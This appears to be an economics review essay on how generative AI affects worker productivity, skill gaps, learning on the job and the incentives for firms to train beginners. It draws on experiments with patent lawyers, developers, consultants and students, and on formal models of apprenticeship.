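*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* offers one explanation of why gaps between workers narrow. It divides each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out, and assumes that AI is usually better at carrying things out. Someone with sound judgment who writes badly therefore gains much more from AI than someone who already judges and writes well. By the same reasoning, AI should do less to narrow the gap between people who differ mainly in judgment.

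### When stronger workers gain more

Running a small business depends heavily on judgment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 business owners in Kenya. Some could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, while others received a written business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But in the published version, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference between the two groups is more certain than the stronger owners' gain.

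Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked out ideas that suited their own business.

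This may also explain why support agents had a different experience. An agent who sends a poor suggestion sees the customer's reply almost at once, but a shopkeeper who cuts prices may need weeks to discover the mistake. The support assistant had also been trained on the work of people who were good at that job, and each agent worked within the firm's procedures. In Kenya, AI supplied ideas, and the ability to tell good ones from bad became more useful.

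Studies of programmers have reached different conclusions about who gains more from AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) analysed data on more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The experiments are better evidence of the assistant's own effect, because developers who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who don't. The larger data set may be more informative about what happens when developers decide for themselves how to use AI.

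### AI agents

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how successive kinds of AI tool affected the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers saved by about 40%. AI agents carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

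Less active developers gained more, but some of them may be senior people who spend most of their time on other work. Software releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and this human effort are strong complements. If reviewing requires experience, agents could make experienced developers more valuable even while helping beginners write far more code.

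Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user understood the subject of the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without having written code. Novices had a success that could be confirmed from the records in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, and everyone else in 5 to 7%.

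Having a software job mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs had a confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits the idea that the agent replaces some coding skill while leaving knowledge of the subject valuable. But Anthropic doesn't know how often the same people would have succeeded without the agent. An accountant who can't program would have produced no program without it, so they may have gained more than a software engineer who succeeds more often. The ratings are another weakness, because the user's expertise and the outcome are both rated from the same transcript. Someone who gives confident instructions and confirms that the result works may score higher on both.

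In a randomised experiment at Alibaba in August 2024, an AI agent handled some standard customer chats alone while workers supervised it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that chats became shorter but customers gave lower ratings to those open to the agent. Workers who took over could usually rescue a chat when the agent couldn't solve a technical problem. They did much worse when the customer was already annoyed, partly because they put in less effort, so the most useful skill in supervising the agent was knowing when to step in early. The experiment was not designed to compare beginners with experts, so it leaves open whether experts gain most from AI that works alone, as Ide and Talamàs predict.

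### How far old tools are a guide

Most of this evidence comes from studies of tools far weaker than those of late 2026. The assistant at the business software company used a model from 2020, and the consultants used GPT-4 in 2023. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviews all tested tools that complete text or answer questions. According to Anthropic, leading models could complete software tasks that would take a person hours by June 2026.

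Results can become outdated within a year. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced developers. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but Fortune reported that they took 19% longer with it. A year later METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in the first trial. It could not say by how much, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

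The measured gains therefore probably understate what current AI adds on tasks it does well, and any 2023 list of tasks that AI can't do is out of date. Who gains most could also change. A tool that is better than beginners but worse than experts narrows the gap between them, while a tool that is better than both can improve everyone's work or do the task without either. Findings about human behaviour, such as the tendency of weaker business owners to act on generic advice, may last longer because they depend less on the quality of the model. Studies of learning, wages and hiring may also be out of date, since most of their data come from the same years.

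### Why equal performance need not mean equal pay

Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes the hopeful reading of these experiments. If junior accountants can do the work of senior ones, the extra pay for education and experience might fall. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps — But Does That Mean It Reduces Inequality?*, accepts the experimental results but doubts that conclusion, because participants all do the same task, while juniors and seniors in real firms usually do different work.

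Consider a law firm in which a junior writes memos and a partner advises clients. In an experiment, both would write memos.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Memos the junior can write in a day | 1 | 3 |
| Memos the partner could write in a day | 2 | 3 |
| Price of a memo | 100 | 30 |
| Junior's daily pay, from memos | 100 | 90 |
| Partner's daily pay, from advice | 500 | 500 |

The experiment would show that AI had completely closed the performance gap, even though the partner's pay had risen from 5 times the junior's to about 5.6 times. The pay ratio depends on how much the price of memos falls. If clients wanted so many more memos that the price stayed at 100, the junior would earn 300 a day and the partner only 1.7 times as much.

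Lichtinger adds that experiments cannot show what happens when a firm gives the memos to AI instead of hiring a junior. The experiments also compare people within one kind of work. If AI raises output mainly in well-paid office jobs and does little for cleaners or care workers, pay gaps between occupations could widen even as performance gaps within each office narrow.

AI can also let more people into an occupation. A 2026 paper by Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum estimates how much AI lowers the expertise each occupation requires. The productivity gains it predicts tend to widen pay gaps, because they are larger in occupations that need more expertise. Easier entry tends to narrow pay gaps, as simplification does in Althoff and Reichardt's model. These are model predictions, and the balance between the two effects varies by occupation.

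When AI helps a beginner match a veteran's output in the same job, the beginner's pay may rise, the veteran's may fall, or the firm may simply make more profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so faster beginners could have earned more, but a firm can raise its targets when everyone gets faster. The assistant may also weaken the position of experienced agents. If a newcomer can match a six-month veteran after two months, the veteran costs less to replace, and the firm has less reason to pay extra to keep them.

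The assistant creates a further problem for the best agents by weakening the property right that Becker thought workers had in their skills. The support firm already had recordings of its best agents' chats, and the assistant spread their methods to colleagues who might otherwise have taken months to learn them. The best agents kept their skills, but those skills became somewhat less scarce. Leigh concludes that even if AI makes wages more equal, total incomes may become less equal, because more of the gains could go to the owners of AI and other capital.

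### Is skill in using AI a new kind of human capital?

Skill in using an AI tool well is general human capital in Becker's sense, because workers can take it to any employer that has the tool, though it is also specific to a technology. It is a separate kind of human capital only if it improves people's work beyond what their intelligence, education and subject knowledge explain.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, report the most direct evidence. They recruited 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others used textbooks, videos and other sources. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for the others. Skill in asking ChatGPT questions and checking its answers predicted who gained most from it, but earlier grades and knowledge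 did not.

The study is small, and 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it. The students were learning how language models work, so those who were good at using one may have found the material easier. The paper also describes its measure of this skill inconsistently, as a self-rating in one place and as something inferred from behaviour in another.

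Studies of working programmers also suggest that practice matters. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude are substantially more successful than newcomers. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article published by the maker of the coding tool Cursor, describes a study in which experienced developers planned more before coding and seemed better at using agents. But people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it, so success may also lead to experience.

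*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) followed industry developers for two days. A coding agent did not help them finish more tasks or work faster, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the code they wrote with the agent was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, but it still mostly did not work as well. Two days is too short to show whether more practice would have closed that gap.

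Other results suggest that skill in using AI is partly ordinary expertise. In Argentina, more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised their work with it better. In Anthropic's data, users who understood the problem succeeded more often. A better test would be to randomly assign people either to learn to use AI or to spend the same time studying something else, then compare how well the two groups do on an unfamiliar subject with a different AI tool. If the group taught to use AI did better, the skill would be real and transferable.

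Even if using AI well is a real skill, it may not stay scarce. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a short guide to which topics to study and in what order. The guide raised their average score from 38% to 45%, though the evidence for this gain is weak, and it seemed to most help those who were worst at using ChatGPT. A short guide may therefore replace part of the skill, and better AI may replace more of it by asking users what they need.

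The skill could also go out of date quickly. At an interest rate of 5%, a skill that loses value at 50% a year is worth less than a seventh as much to a beginner as one that loses value at 2% a year. At the faster rate, people would do better to learn a little with each new tool than to pay for a long course.

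## Do people still learn when AI helps them work?

A lawyer may write a better contract with AI without becoming a better lawyer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes aided performance, which is how well someone works with the AI, from unaided performance, which is how well the same person works without the AI after having used it. Aided performance depends on the person's skill, what the AI supplies and how well the person uses it, so only unaided performance shows whether the person has learned anything.

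Suppose two trainees each score 50 out of 100 on their first contract. One practises with AI for a year and then scores 80 with it, but would score 55 without it. The other practises without AI and reaches 65. An employer who reads only the finished contracts will see that the first trainee is 15 points ahead, but not that the same trainee would be 10 points behind without AI.

The deficit can affect pay even if workers always have the AI. Rival firms can buy the same tool, so competition should lead employers to pay for what a worker adds to it. A trainee who can only pass on a contract the AI wrote adds nothing beyond what any other subscriber could. A test taken without AI is an imperfect measure of what a worker adds, because it leaves out skill in using the tool, but it does show whether someone could spot a bad clause. The skills in this section are mostly specific to an occupation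 or a task, but they are general in Becker's sense because other firms can use them too.

### The patent-lawyer experiment

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months. They gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers an AI drafting assistant that Google had not yet released, while the other 43 kept their usual legal tools. The assistant could rewrite a passage, add text, comment on a draft from a reader's point of view and look for inconsistencies.

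Patent drafting suits this kind of study because small word choices have legal effects. A patent's claims define what the owner can stop others from making. A lawyer who writes that a part is "essential" may needlessly narrow that protection, a mistake known as "patent profanity". Junior lawyers learn to avoid such mistakes over years of supervised practice.

The lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention after about 10 days and again after about 90. Those with the assistant could use it for these drafts. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Two lawyers from an outside firm marked each piece of work without knowing who had used the assistant.

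Lawyers' drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved more than senior ones. On the review done without AI, lawyers who had worked with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on work and training, so AI did not erode skill overall. But seniors gained 0.45 standard deviations and juniors gained nothing on average. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more juniors did well and more did badly. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

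### How much the patent result can bear

About a third of the lawyers did not finish. Park (2026) gives the numbers for each task in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper.

| | Started | Finished first draft | Finished second draft | Finished unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI assistant | 90 | 70 | 67 | 62 |
| Without it | 43 | 35 | 31 | 29 |

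The two groups lost people at similar rates, 31% and 33%, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. If struggling juniors stayed to the end with the assistant but gave up without it, the comparison would make AI look worse for juniors than it was.

The small number of juniors is a bigger problem. Only 24 finished the unaided review, 17 who had worked with the assistant and 7 who had worked without it. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference in average scores is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors may have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost as much. The wider spread of their scores is also uncertain, since one or two unusual results can greatly change the spread in a group of seven.

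The seniors' result is more reliable because it comes from 45 lawyers with the assistant and 22 without it, but the same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5. Adjusting for differences between firms and lawyers can narrow these margins, but probably not enough to show that seniors learned more than juniors. The evidence that the assistant improved drafts written with its help is stronger, because more lawyers finished those tasks and the gain appeared twice.

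The choice of test may also have favoured seniors. Park notes that reviewing other people's drafts is close to what senior lawyers already do without AI. The experiment had no unaided drafting task, so it could have missed an improvement in juniors' ability to write claims. An AI system had produced the faulty draft that everyone corrected, and seniors who had spent three months correcting an AI's text may have learned to recognise its mistakes. That skill is useful but narrower than legal judgment.

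Google ran and paid for the study and employs Autor's six co-authors, and the law firms regularly draft patents for it. MIT's research-ethics committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. The study plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants and made the group with the assistant twice as large as the comparison group, partly because of Google's "product user acquisition goals". The smaller comparison group made the results for juniors less precise. However, outsiders marked the work blind, which limits bias, and a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to draw attention to the finding that juniors learned nothing.

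### When the gain disappears with the tool

A much shorter experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group showed a similar gap between aided work and learning. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave each consultant two 90-minute data science tasks well outside their normal work. One group could use ChatGPT and had 20 minutes of training in it, while the other had the same amount of training in Stack Overflow and similar public sources.

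The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction, on a scale based on the work of the firm's own data scientists. Consultants who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. When everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the group that had used it did no better than the other group. The ChatGPT group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

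This is weaker evidence of harm than it may look. The ChatGPT group produced far better work and apparently knew no less afterwards. The comparison group spent up to three hours on the same problems, with sources that data scientists use, so both groups may have learned a little. Many people also dropped out. The trial involved 986 consultants (573 according to the paper's abstract), and 487 handed in work.

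Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) did find that people learned less with AI. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete a short task with a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the group without AI, and was not significantly faster at the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, puts this gap at 0.74 standard deviations.

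Developers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library worked. AI users who asked for explanations did well on the quiz, while those who handed over the coding did badly. But Shen and Tamkin sorted people into these groups afterwards from screen recordings, and some groups had only a handful of members. The developers who asked for explanations might have learned more than the others whatever tool they used.

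Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving different kinds of AI to pupils at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils took part during ordinary mathematics lessons. After the teacher had explained a topic, some classes practised with an assistant much like ChatGPT. Others used a version that had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers. A third group of classes had only their notes and textbooks. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

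| Practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Assistant that gave hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary assistant simply asked it for the answer. They did not think they had learned less than their classmates. The assistant that gave hints prevented the harm, but although it greatly raised practice scores, it did not measurably raise exam scores.

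### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found that people do learn when AI helps them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a supervised test without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

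Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort, when tested a day later without AI. A second experiment gave similar results. It also included a group that could read a cover letter written by AI but not edit it, and this group improved as much as the people who practised with AI. People apparently learned from seeing a good example close to what they needed to write.

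Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues ran a trial with law students working on unfamiliar legal material. One group had AI from the start and the other received it only at the end. In a middle stage, when neither group had AI, the students who had used it earlier did better. Schwarcz discusses the trial in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, and argues that legal training prepares people well for using AI because it teaches them to ask for the counterargument. Students who understand a set of cases better at the start will do better on later questions about them, so what they learned may not help with the next client's problem.

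When students used AI for a final revision of their work, the weakest answers tended to improve and the strongest could get worse, according to the legal technology blog Midwest Frontier AI. The blog also cites a warning from Schwarcz and colleagues that new lawyers who use AI for a long time may never learn to work through a hard question by themselves.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement would make sense if AI helps people learn when it gives them something to think about and hinders them when it does the thinking for them. The review of experiments also covers a set of trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The Turkish schools provide the best support for this explanation because the pupils there did not choose which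 version they got.

The results also depend on what the test asks people to do. Someone can learn from a good cover letter written by AI because it is a useful model for the next one, but the answer to one algebra problem is almost no help with another. Workplaces contain both kinds of task. A junior lawyer may learn the standard form of a patent claim from an AI draft but learn little from it about how broadly to claim a new invention, because that judgment changes with each invention.

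Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few days. They can show that someone failed to learn from one exercise, but not whether such losses add up over thousands of exercises. The loss could grow as an employee falls further behind, or shrink as the employee gets used to the tool and starts to question it. A one-month trial of the support agents whose AI assistant sometimes failed would have found almost no learning, while a three-month trial would have found some.

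In the patent experiment, the assistant's effect on drafts rose only from 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations after lawyers had practiced with it for three months. The comparison is rough because the second task was harder and Google updated the tool during that time, but there is little sign that the lawyers were quickly developing a separate skill in using AI.

### Output now or skill later

Workers learn much of what they know as a by-product of their work, which economists call learning by doing. In Cai's (2026) model, AI raises output now but slows learning by doing, much as simplification does in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

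Suppose a beginner has 40 units of skill, each of which produces 1 thousand a year, and learns 3 more units each year. With AI, the beginner produces an extra 8 thousand a year but learns only 2 units. In the first year, the AI user produces 48 thousand and an otherwise identical colleague without AI produces 40 thousand. After eight years, both produce 64 thousand. After ten, the AI user produces 68 thousand and the colleague 70 thousand. If the colleague then starts using AI too, the colleague's output rises to 78 thousand.

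That does not make AI a bad choice for the beginner, since the extra output came first. In any one year, a worker who receives the full value of what they produce does better to use AI if

$$a > \ell \times V(n)$$

where $a$ is the extra output this year, $\ell$ is the amount of skill the worker fails to learn and $V(n)$ is Ben-Porath's value of a unit of skill with $n$ years left to work, again at an interest rate of 5%. Amounts are in thousands.

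| Years left to work | Skill loses value at | Extra output this year | Value of the unit not learned | Net effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% a year | 8 | 13.4 | −5.4 |
| 10 | 2% a year | 8 | 7.2 | +0.8 |
| 40 | 10% a year | 8 | 6.7 | +1.3 |

The same tool is worth using for someone close to retirement but not for a beginner, unless the beginner's skill will soon be out of date. People who worry about lost learning therefore assume that the skill will keep most of its market value.

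The answer can also depend on how the beginner uses AI. If asking for explanations cut the lost learning from one unit to half a unit, the loss in the first row would fall to 6.7 thousand, and AI would be worth using even for a skill that lasts.

People can weigh this trade only if they notice that they are learning less. The Turkish pupils did not notice, and the consultants ended up trusting ChatGPT too much. Beginners may also be the heaviest users. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Signal, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did six months after starting to use OpenAI's tools. Firms also have reason to prefer immediate output to learning, since trained workers can leave and take their general skills with them.

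### Does expertise have to come first?

The patent experiment has encouraged the view that people need some expertise before AI can help them gain more. An experienced lawyer can compare a suggested claim with what they would have written and learn from any differences, but a beginner has nothing to compare it with. Senior engineers in the interview study *From Junior to Senior* (2026) similarly said they steered AI with instincts they had formed before it existed. Juniors worked faster with AI but felt less ownership of the results, and some felt like impostors. However, these are people's impressions of their own learning, and the Turkish pupils' impressions of theirs were wrong.

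*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming exercises and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice looked more dependent on AI improved more slowly. The study found no such slowdown among users who had been on teams for leading international competitions.

The study offers selection as an alternative explanation to expertise. Competitions that forbid AI select people who have acquired the skill, so they admit those who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it to avoid practice. The elite group would then contain good users of AI because of how it was chosen, whatever its members knew at the start. Something similar could be true of senior lawyers, who have survived years of selection by their firms.

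Several experiments contradict the strong form of the claim. The law students learned from AI while working on unfamiliar material. The less educated Argentine adults and some of the support agents kept some of their gains when they no longer had the AI. Few of these people had much expertise in the task.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Experts already know which part of a task they need to think through themselves, while beginners often need a teacher, or a tool that withholds the answer, to make them do that thinking. The Turkish experiment supports the point about beginners, but only to the extent that hints prevented harm. The counterexamples come mostly from short tasks with fairly clear answers, so they provide little evidence about the professional judgment that takes a patent lawyer seven years to acquire. The main evidence about that judgment still comes from 24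 junior lawyers.

A much larger trial could settle it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 standard deviations among juniors, researchers would need about 155 of them to finish, half with AI and half without. To show that seniors gain 0.45 standard deviations more than juniors, they would need roughly 620 lawyers, nearly seven times as many as finished the patent experiment.

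## Who will train beginners if AI does the work they learned from?

Even someone who would learn quickly from working with AI first has to find an employer. Most professions train people in junior jobs, and employers offer those jobs partly because junior work is useful to them. If AI does that work for less money, employers have less reason to hire beginners, although they may still want experts in ten years. Four economic models of this problem from 2025 and 2026 differ on what, if anything, goes wrong. In all four, skill is general in Becker's sense, but in two it loses value outside one industry or sector.

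### How beginners pay for training

In Becker's theory, workers pay for general training by accepting a low wage while they learn. If the training costs more than a beginner produces, the beginner would have to pay the employer, which few people can afford. It is also hard to borrow the money, because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. Beginners can offer cheap, useful work instead. *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. The fees cover the lawyer's salary and repay the firm for the training.

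The work beginners do in exchange for training doesn't have to teach them anything. Luis Rayo, who studies apprenticeships with Garicano, gave examples in Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine: bank interns copyedit spreadsheets, medical residents draw blood, and kitchen staff chop vegetables for months or years. Beginners can only offer simple work like this because they don't yet know enough to do more.

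Some employers pay for general training, although under Becker's theory competitive firms should not. German firms, for example, have long paid part of the cost of apprenticeships. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in 1998. A firm that trains someone learns how able that person is, while rival firms see only that the person is looking for a job. Because firms try to keep their best people, rivals suspect that anyone who leaves is below average and offer less.

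Suppose everyone produces 40 thousand a year without training. After training, half the workers, the able ones, produce 70 thousand and the rest produce 50 thousand. Firms keep most of their able workers, so only one job-seeker in ten is able. Rival firms can't tell which ones are, so they offer what the average job-seeker produces, 52 thousand. The firm can keep an able worker by paying slightly more than that, and it gains almost 18 thousand a year even though the skill is useful everywhere. German data gave the theory some support. Apprentices who left their firm for military service later earned more than those who stayed, and other employers had no reason to suspect that their firm hadn't wanted them.

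AI could weaken this reason to train. If it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of worker, as it did among customer-support agents, able workers might produce 62 and the others 58. Rivals would then offer about 58, and the firm would make less than 4 a year from an able worker instead of almost 18.

### When junior work is no longer worth enough

Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, showed that a firm can also profit from general training when rivals know exactly how good its workers are, as long as it teaches slowly. In their model, an expert trains a novice who has no money and can leave at any time. The novice stays only to learn more, and the expert keeps everything the novice produces until the training ends.

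Suppose a fully trained person produces $Y$ a year, the interest rate is $r$ and training lasts $T$ years. A novice who leaves at time $t$, able to produce $y(t)$ a year, takes away knowledge worth $y(t)/r$. One who stays gets nothing until the end of training, and then has knowledge worth $Y/r$. The expert can therefore teach only up to the point where the novice is just willing to stay:

$$y(t) = Y e^{-r(T-t)}$$

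The novice's output grows at the rate of interest, so each year of it has the same value to the expert when discounted to the start of training. The expert's total income from the novice is

$$T \, Y e^{-rT}$$

A longer training period gives the firm more years of free labour, but the novice has to start with less knowledge and so produces less. The expression is largest when $T = 1/r$, and the novice then starts by producing $Y/e$. The number $e$, about 2.72, is the base of natural logarithms and appears here because the novice's output grows like compound interest. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the published version of *Relational knowledge transfers*. The firm teaches the novice for free until they can produce about 37% of a fully trained person's output, and the novice receives the rest of the knowledge in exchange for work.

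In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI that does the simpler work, so a novice's work has value only once they can outperform it. The effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who only just outperforms AI. If the ratio is above $e$, the expert would have started the novice above AI's level even without AI, and training is at least as profitable as before. If it is below $e$, the expert must give away more knowledge and has less left to sell.

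The table applies the formula with a 10% interest rate. Amounts are in thousands. The last column gives the firm's income from one trainee, discounted to the start of training.

| Output of a novice who just beats AI | Output of a graduate | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's income from the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 10 years | 736 |
| 120 | 200 | 1.7 | 5 years | 613 |
| 180 | 200 | 1.1 | 1 year | 190 |
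| 120 | 360 | 3.0 | 10 years | 1,324 |

If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs the firm 250 thousand, the firm stops training in the third case. In the second case training is less profitable than before but still worthwhile, so a ratio below $e$ is a warning sign but does not by itself end apprenticeships. In the last case AI also makes graduates more productive, so training is more profitable than before. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between two effects: AI raises the level a junior lawyer must reach to be useful, and it also raises what a fully trained lawyer can bill.

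The threshold is exactly $e$ only under the model's assumptions, including that an expert can pass on knowledge instantly and at no cost. More generally, beginners need a wide enough gap between what AI can do and what an expert can do with AI.

In the second case, the trainee becomes an expert in five years instead of ten, because the firm can no longer hold back lessons to prolong the cheap labour. Trainees may therefore benefit when AI shortens their training, as long as firms still hire them.

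### When beginners work with weaker teachers

AI could also slow economic growth without reducing the number of junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies tacit knowledge, which beginners pick up by working alongside experts. A beginner and an expert can't write a complete contract for this training, because no court could check whether the expert had passed on good judgment. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow, so again they can offer only their work in exchange.

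In Ide's model, each expert needs routine tasks done by novices or machines. A novice who works with an expert later becomes as skilled as that expert, so novices accept lower wages to work with better experts. But wages cannot fall below zero. Ide treats a zero wage as a stand-in for very low pay relative to hours, and mentions junior investment bankers who routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week. The best experts have more applicants than places, and novices would pay to work with them. Because the wage floor prevents this, these experts earn less from teaching than it is worth to novices. When machines can do more of the tasks, these experts hire too few novices.

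The novices they turn away still find jobs, but with less skilled experts. They learn less and later have less to teach. In the simplest version of the model, output grows from one generation to the next by the factor

$$1 + g = n^{\theta}$$

where $n$ is the number of novices working with each active expert and $\theta$ measures how widely experts differ in skill. In one of Ide's illustrations, $\theta$ is 0.5 and automation reduces $n$ from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by 68% at once, but growth per generation falls from 30% to 10%. After three generations, output is about what it would have been without the automation, and from then on it is lower.

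The September 2025 version of the paper also included rough estimates for the United States. Ide combined other economists' forecasts of the one-time gain from AI with the slower growth that the model predicts.

| Share of entry-level tasks that AI automates | One-time gain in output | Fall in annual growth | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 0.05 percentage points | 2.72% lower |
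| 30% | 7% | 0.35 percentage points | 14.15% lower |

The slower growth cancels the one-time gain within 15 years in the first case and 20 in the second. If beginners lost these opportunities for only 20 years, growth would recover afterward, but the gain from AI would be permanently lost.

Ide stressed that these estimates were not forecasts, and they do not appear in the main text of the June 2026 version. Ide assumed that about 65% of economic growth comes from people passing on tacit knowledge. Halving that share would cut the larger estimate by about three quarters, from 0.35 to 0.08 percentage points. The estimates leave out new ideas that AI produces or helps people find.

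The result could reverse if AI saves experts enough time. Suppose an expert runs one project with four juniors, and AI takes over half of the juniors' tasks. If the expert still runs one project, two juniors lose a good teacher. But if the expert now has time to run three, six juniors can learn from them instead of four. Ide therefore suggests tracking how many juniors work with the best experts, since the total number of junior jobs could stay the same while beginners move to worse teachers.

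Studies from before generative AI suggest that a first employer can affect a worker's career for a long time. Ide cites a study finding that economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. In Spain, young people with better access to large first employers had persistently higher earnings, apparently in part because they learned more. These studies support the link between first jobs and later skill, but not the prediction that AI will send beginners to weaker experts.

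Ide also considers AI assistants that give experts some of the tacit knowledge they did not acquire as novices. These assistants reduce the damage from automation but give novices less reason to accept low pay in return for learning.

### When no firm counts the learning it destroys

In Ide's model, a beginner with enough money could buy a place with a good expert. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, describe a problem that money in the hands of individual beginners would not solve. In their model, people learn by doing tasks, and everyone in an industry learns faster when people do a wider range of them:

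$$\phi = \delta (f - \tau)$$

Here $\phi$ is the yearly growth of a worker's skill, $f$ is the range of tasks in the industry, $\tau$ is the range that machines do, and $\delta$ is how much people learn from each task they do. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each one that people do adds 0.025% a year to their skill. If machines do 20 of them, skill grows by 2% a year and is 49% higher after twenty years. If machines do 60, skill grows by 1% a year and is 22% higher after twenty years.

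A firm that automates a task keeps all the savings, but it makes the industry's future workforce less skilled. Because workers move between firms, the firm that automated bears little of that loss. Becker would answer that workers can accept lower pay in exchange for the chance to learn. Afrouzi and colleagues reply that no single worker can offer enough to change the firm's decision.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers could save $10,000 by automating a task, but each worker would lose learning worth $150. The workers would lose $15,000 in total, so it would be better overall not to automate. But at least 67 workers would each have to offer to give up $150 to outweigh the firm's savings. One worker's offer wouldn't change the firm's decision, and each worker would rather let the others pay, so the firm automates.

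This can leave two similar economies in very different positions. In one, people have learned a lot, so skilled labour is plentiful and therefore cheap, firms automate less, and people go on learning. In the other, people have learned little, and because skilled labour is scarce and expensive, firms automate more and leave few tasks to learn from. In the April 2026 version of the model, people are better off in the high-learning economy, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so shareholders have little reason to push for the better one.

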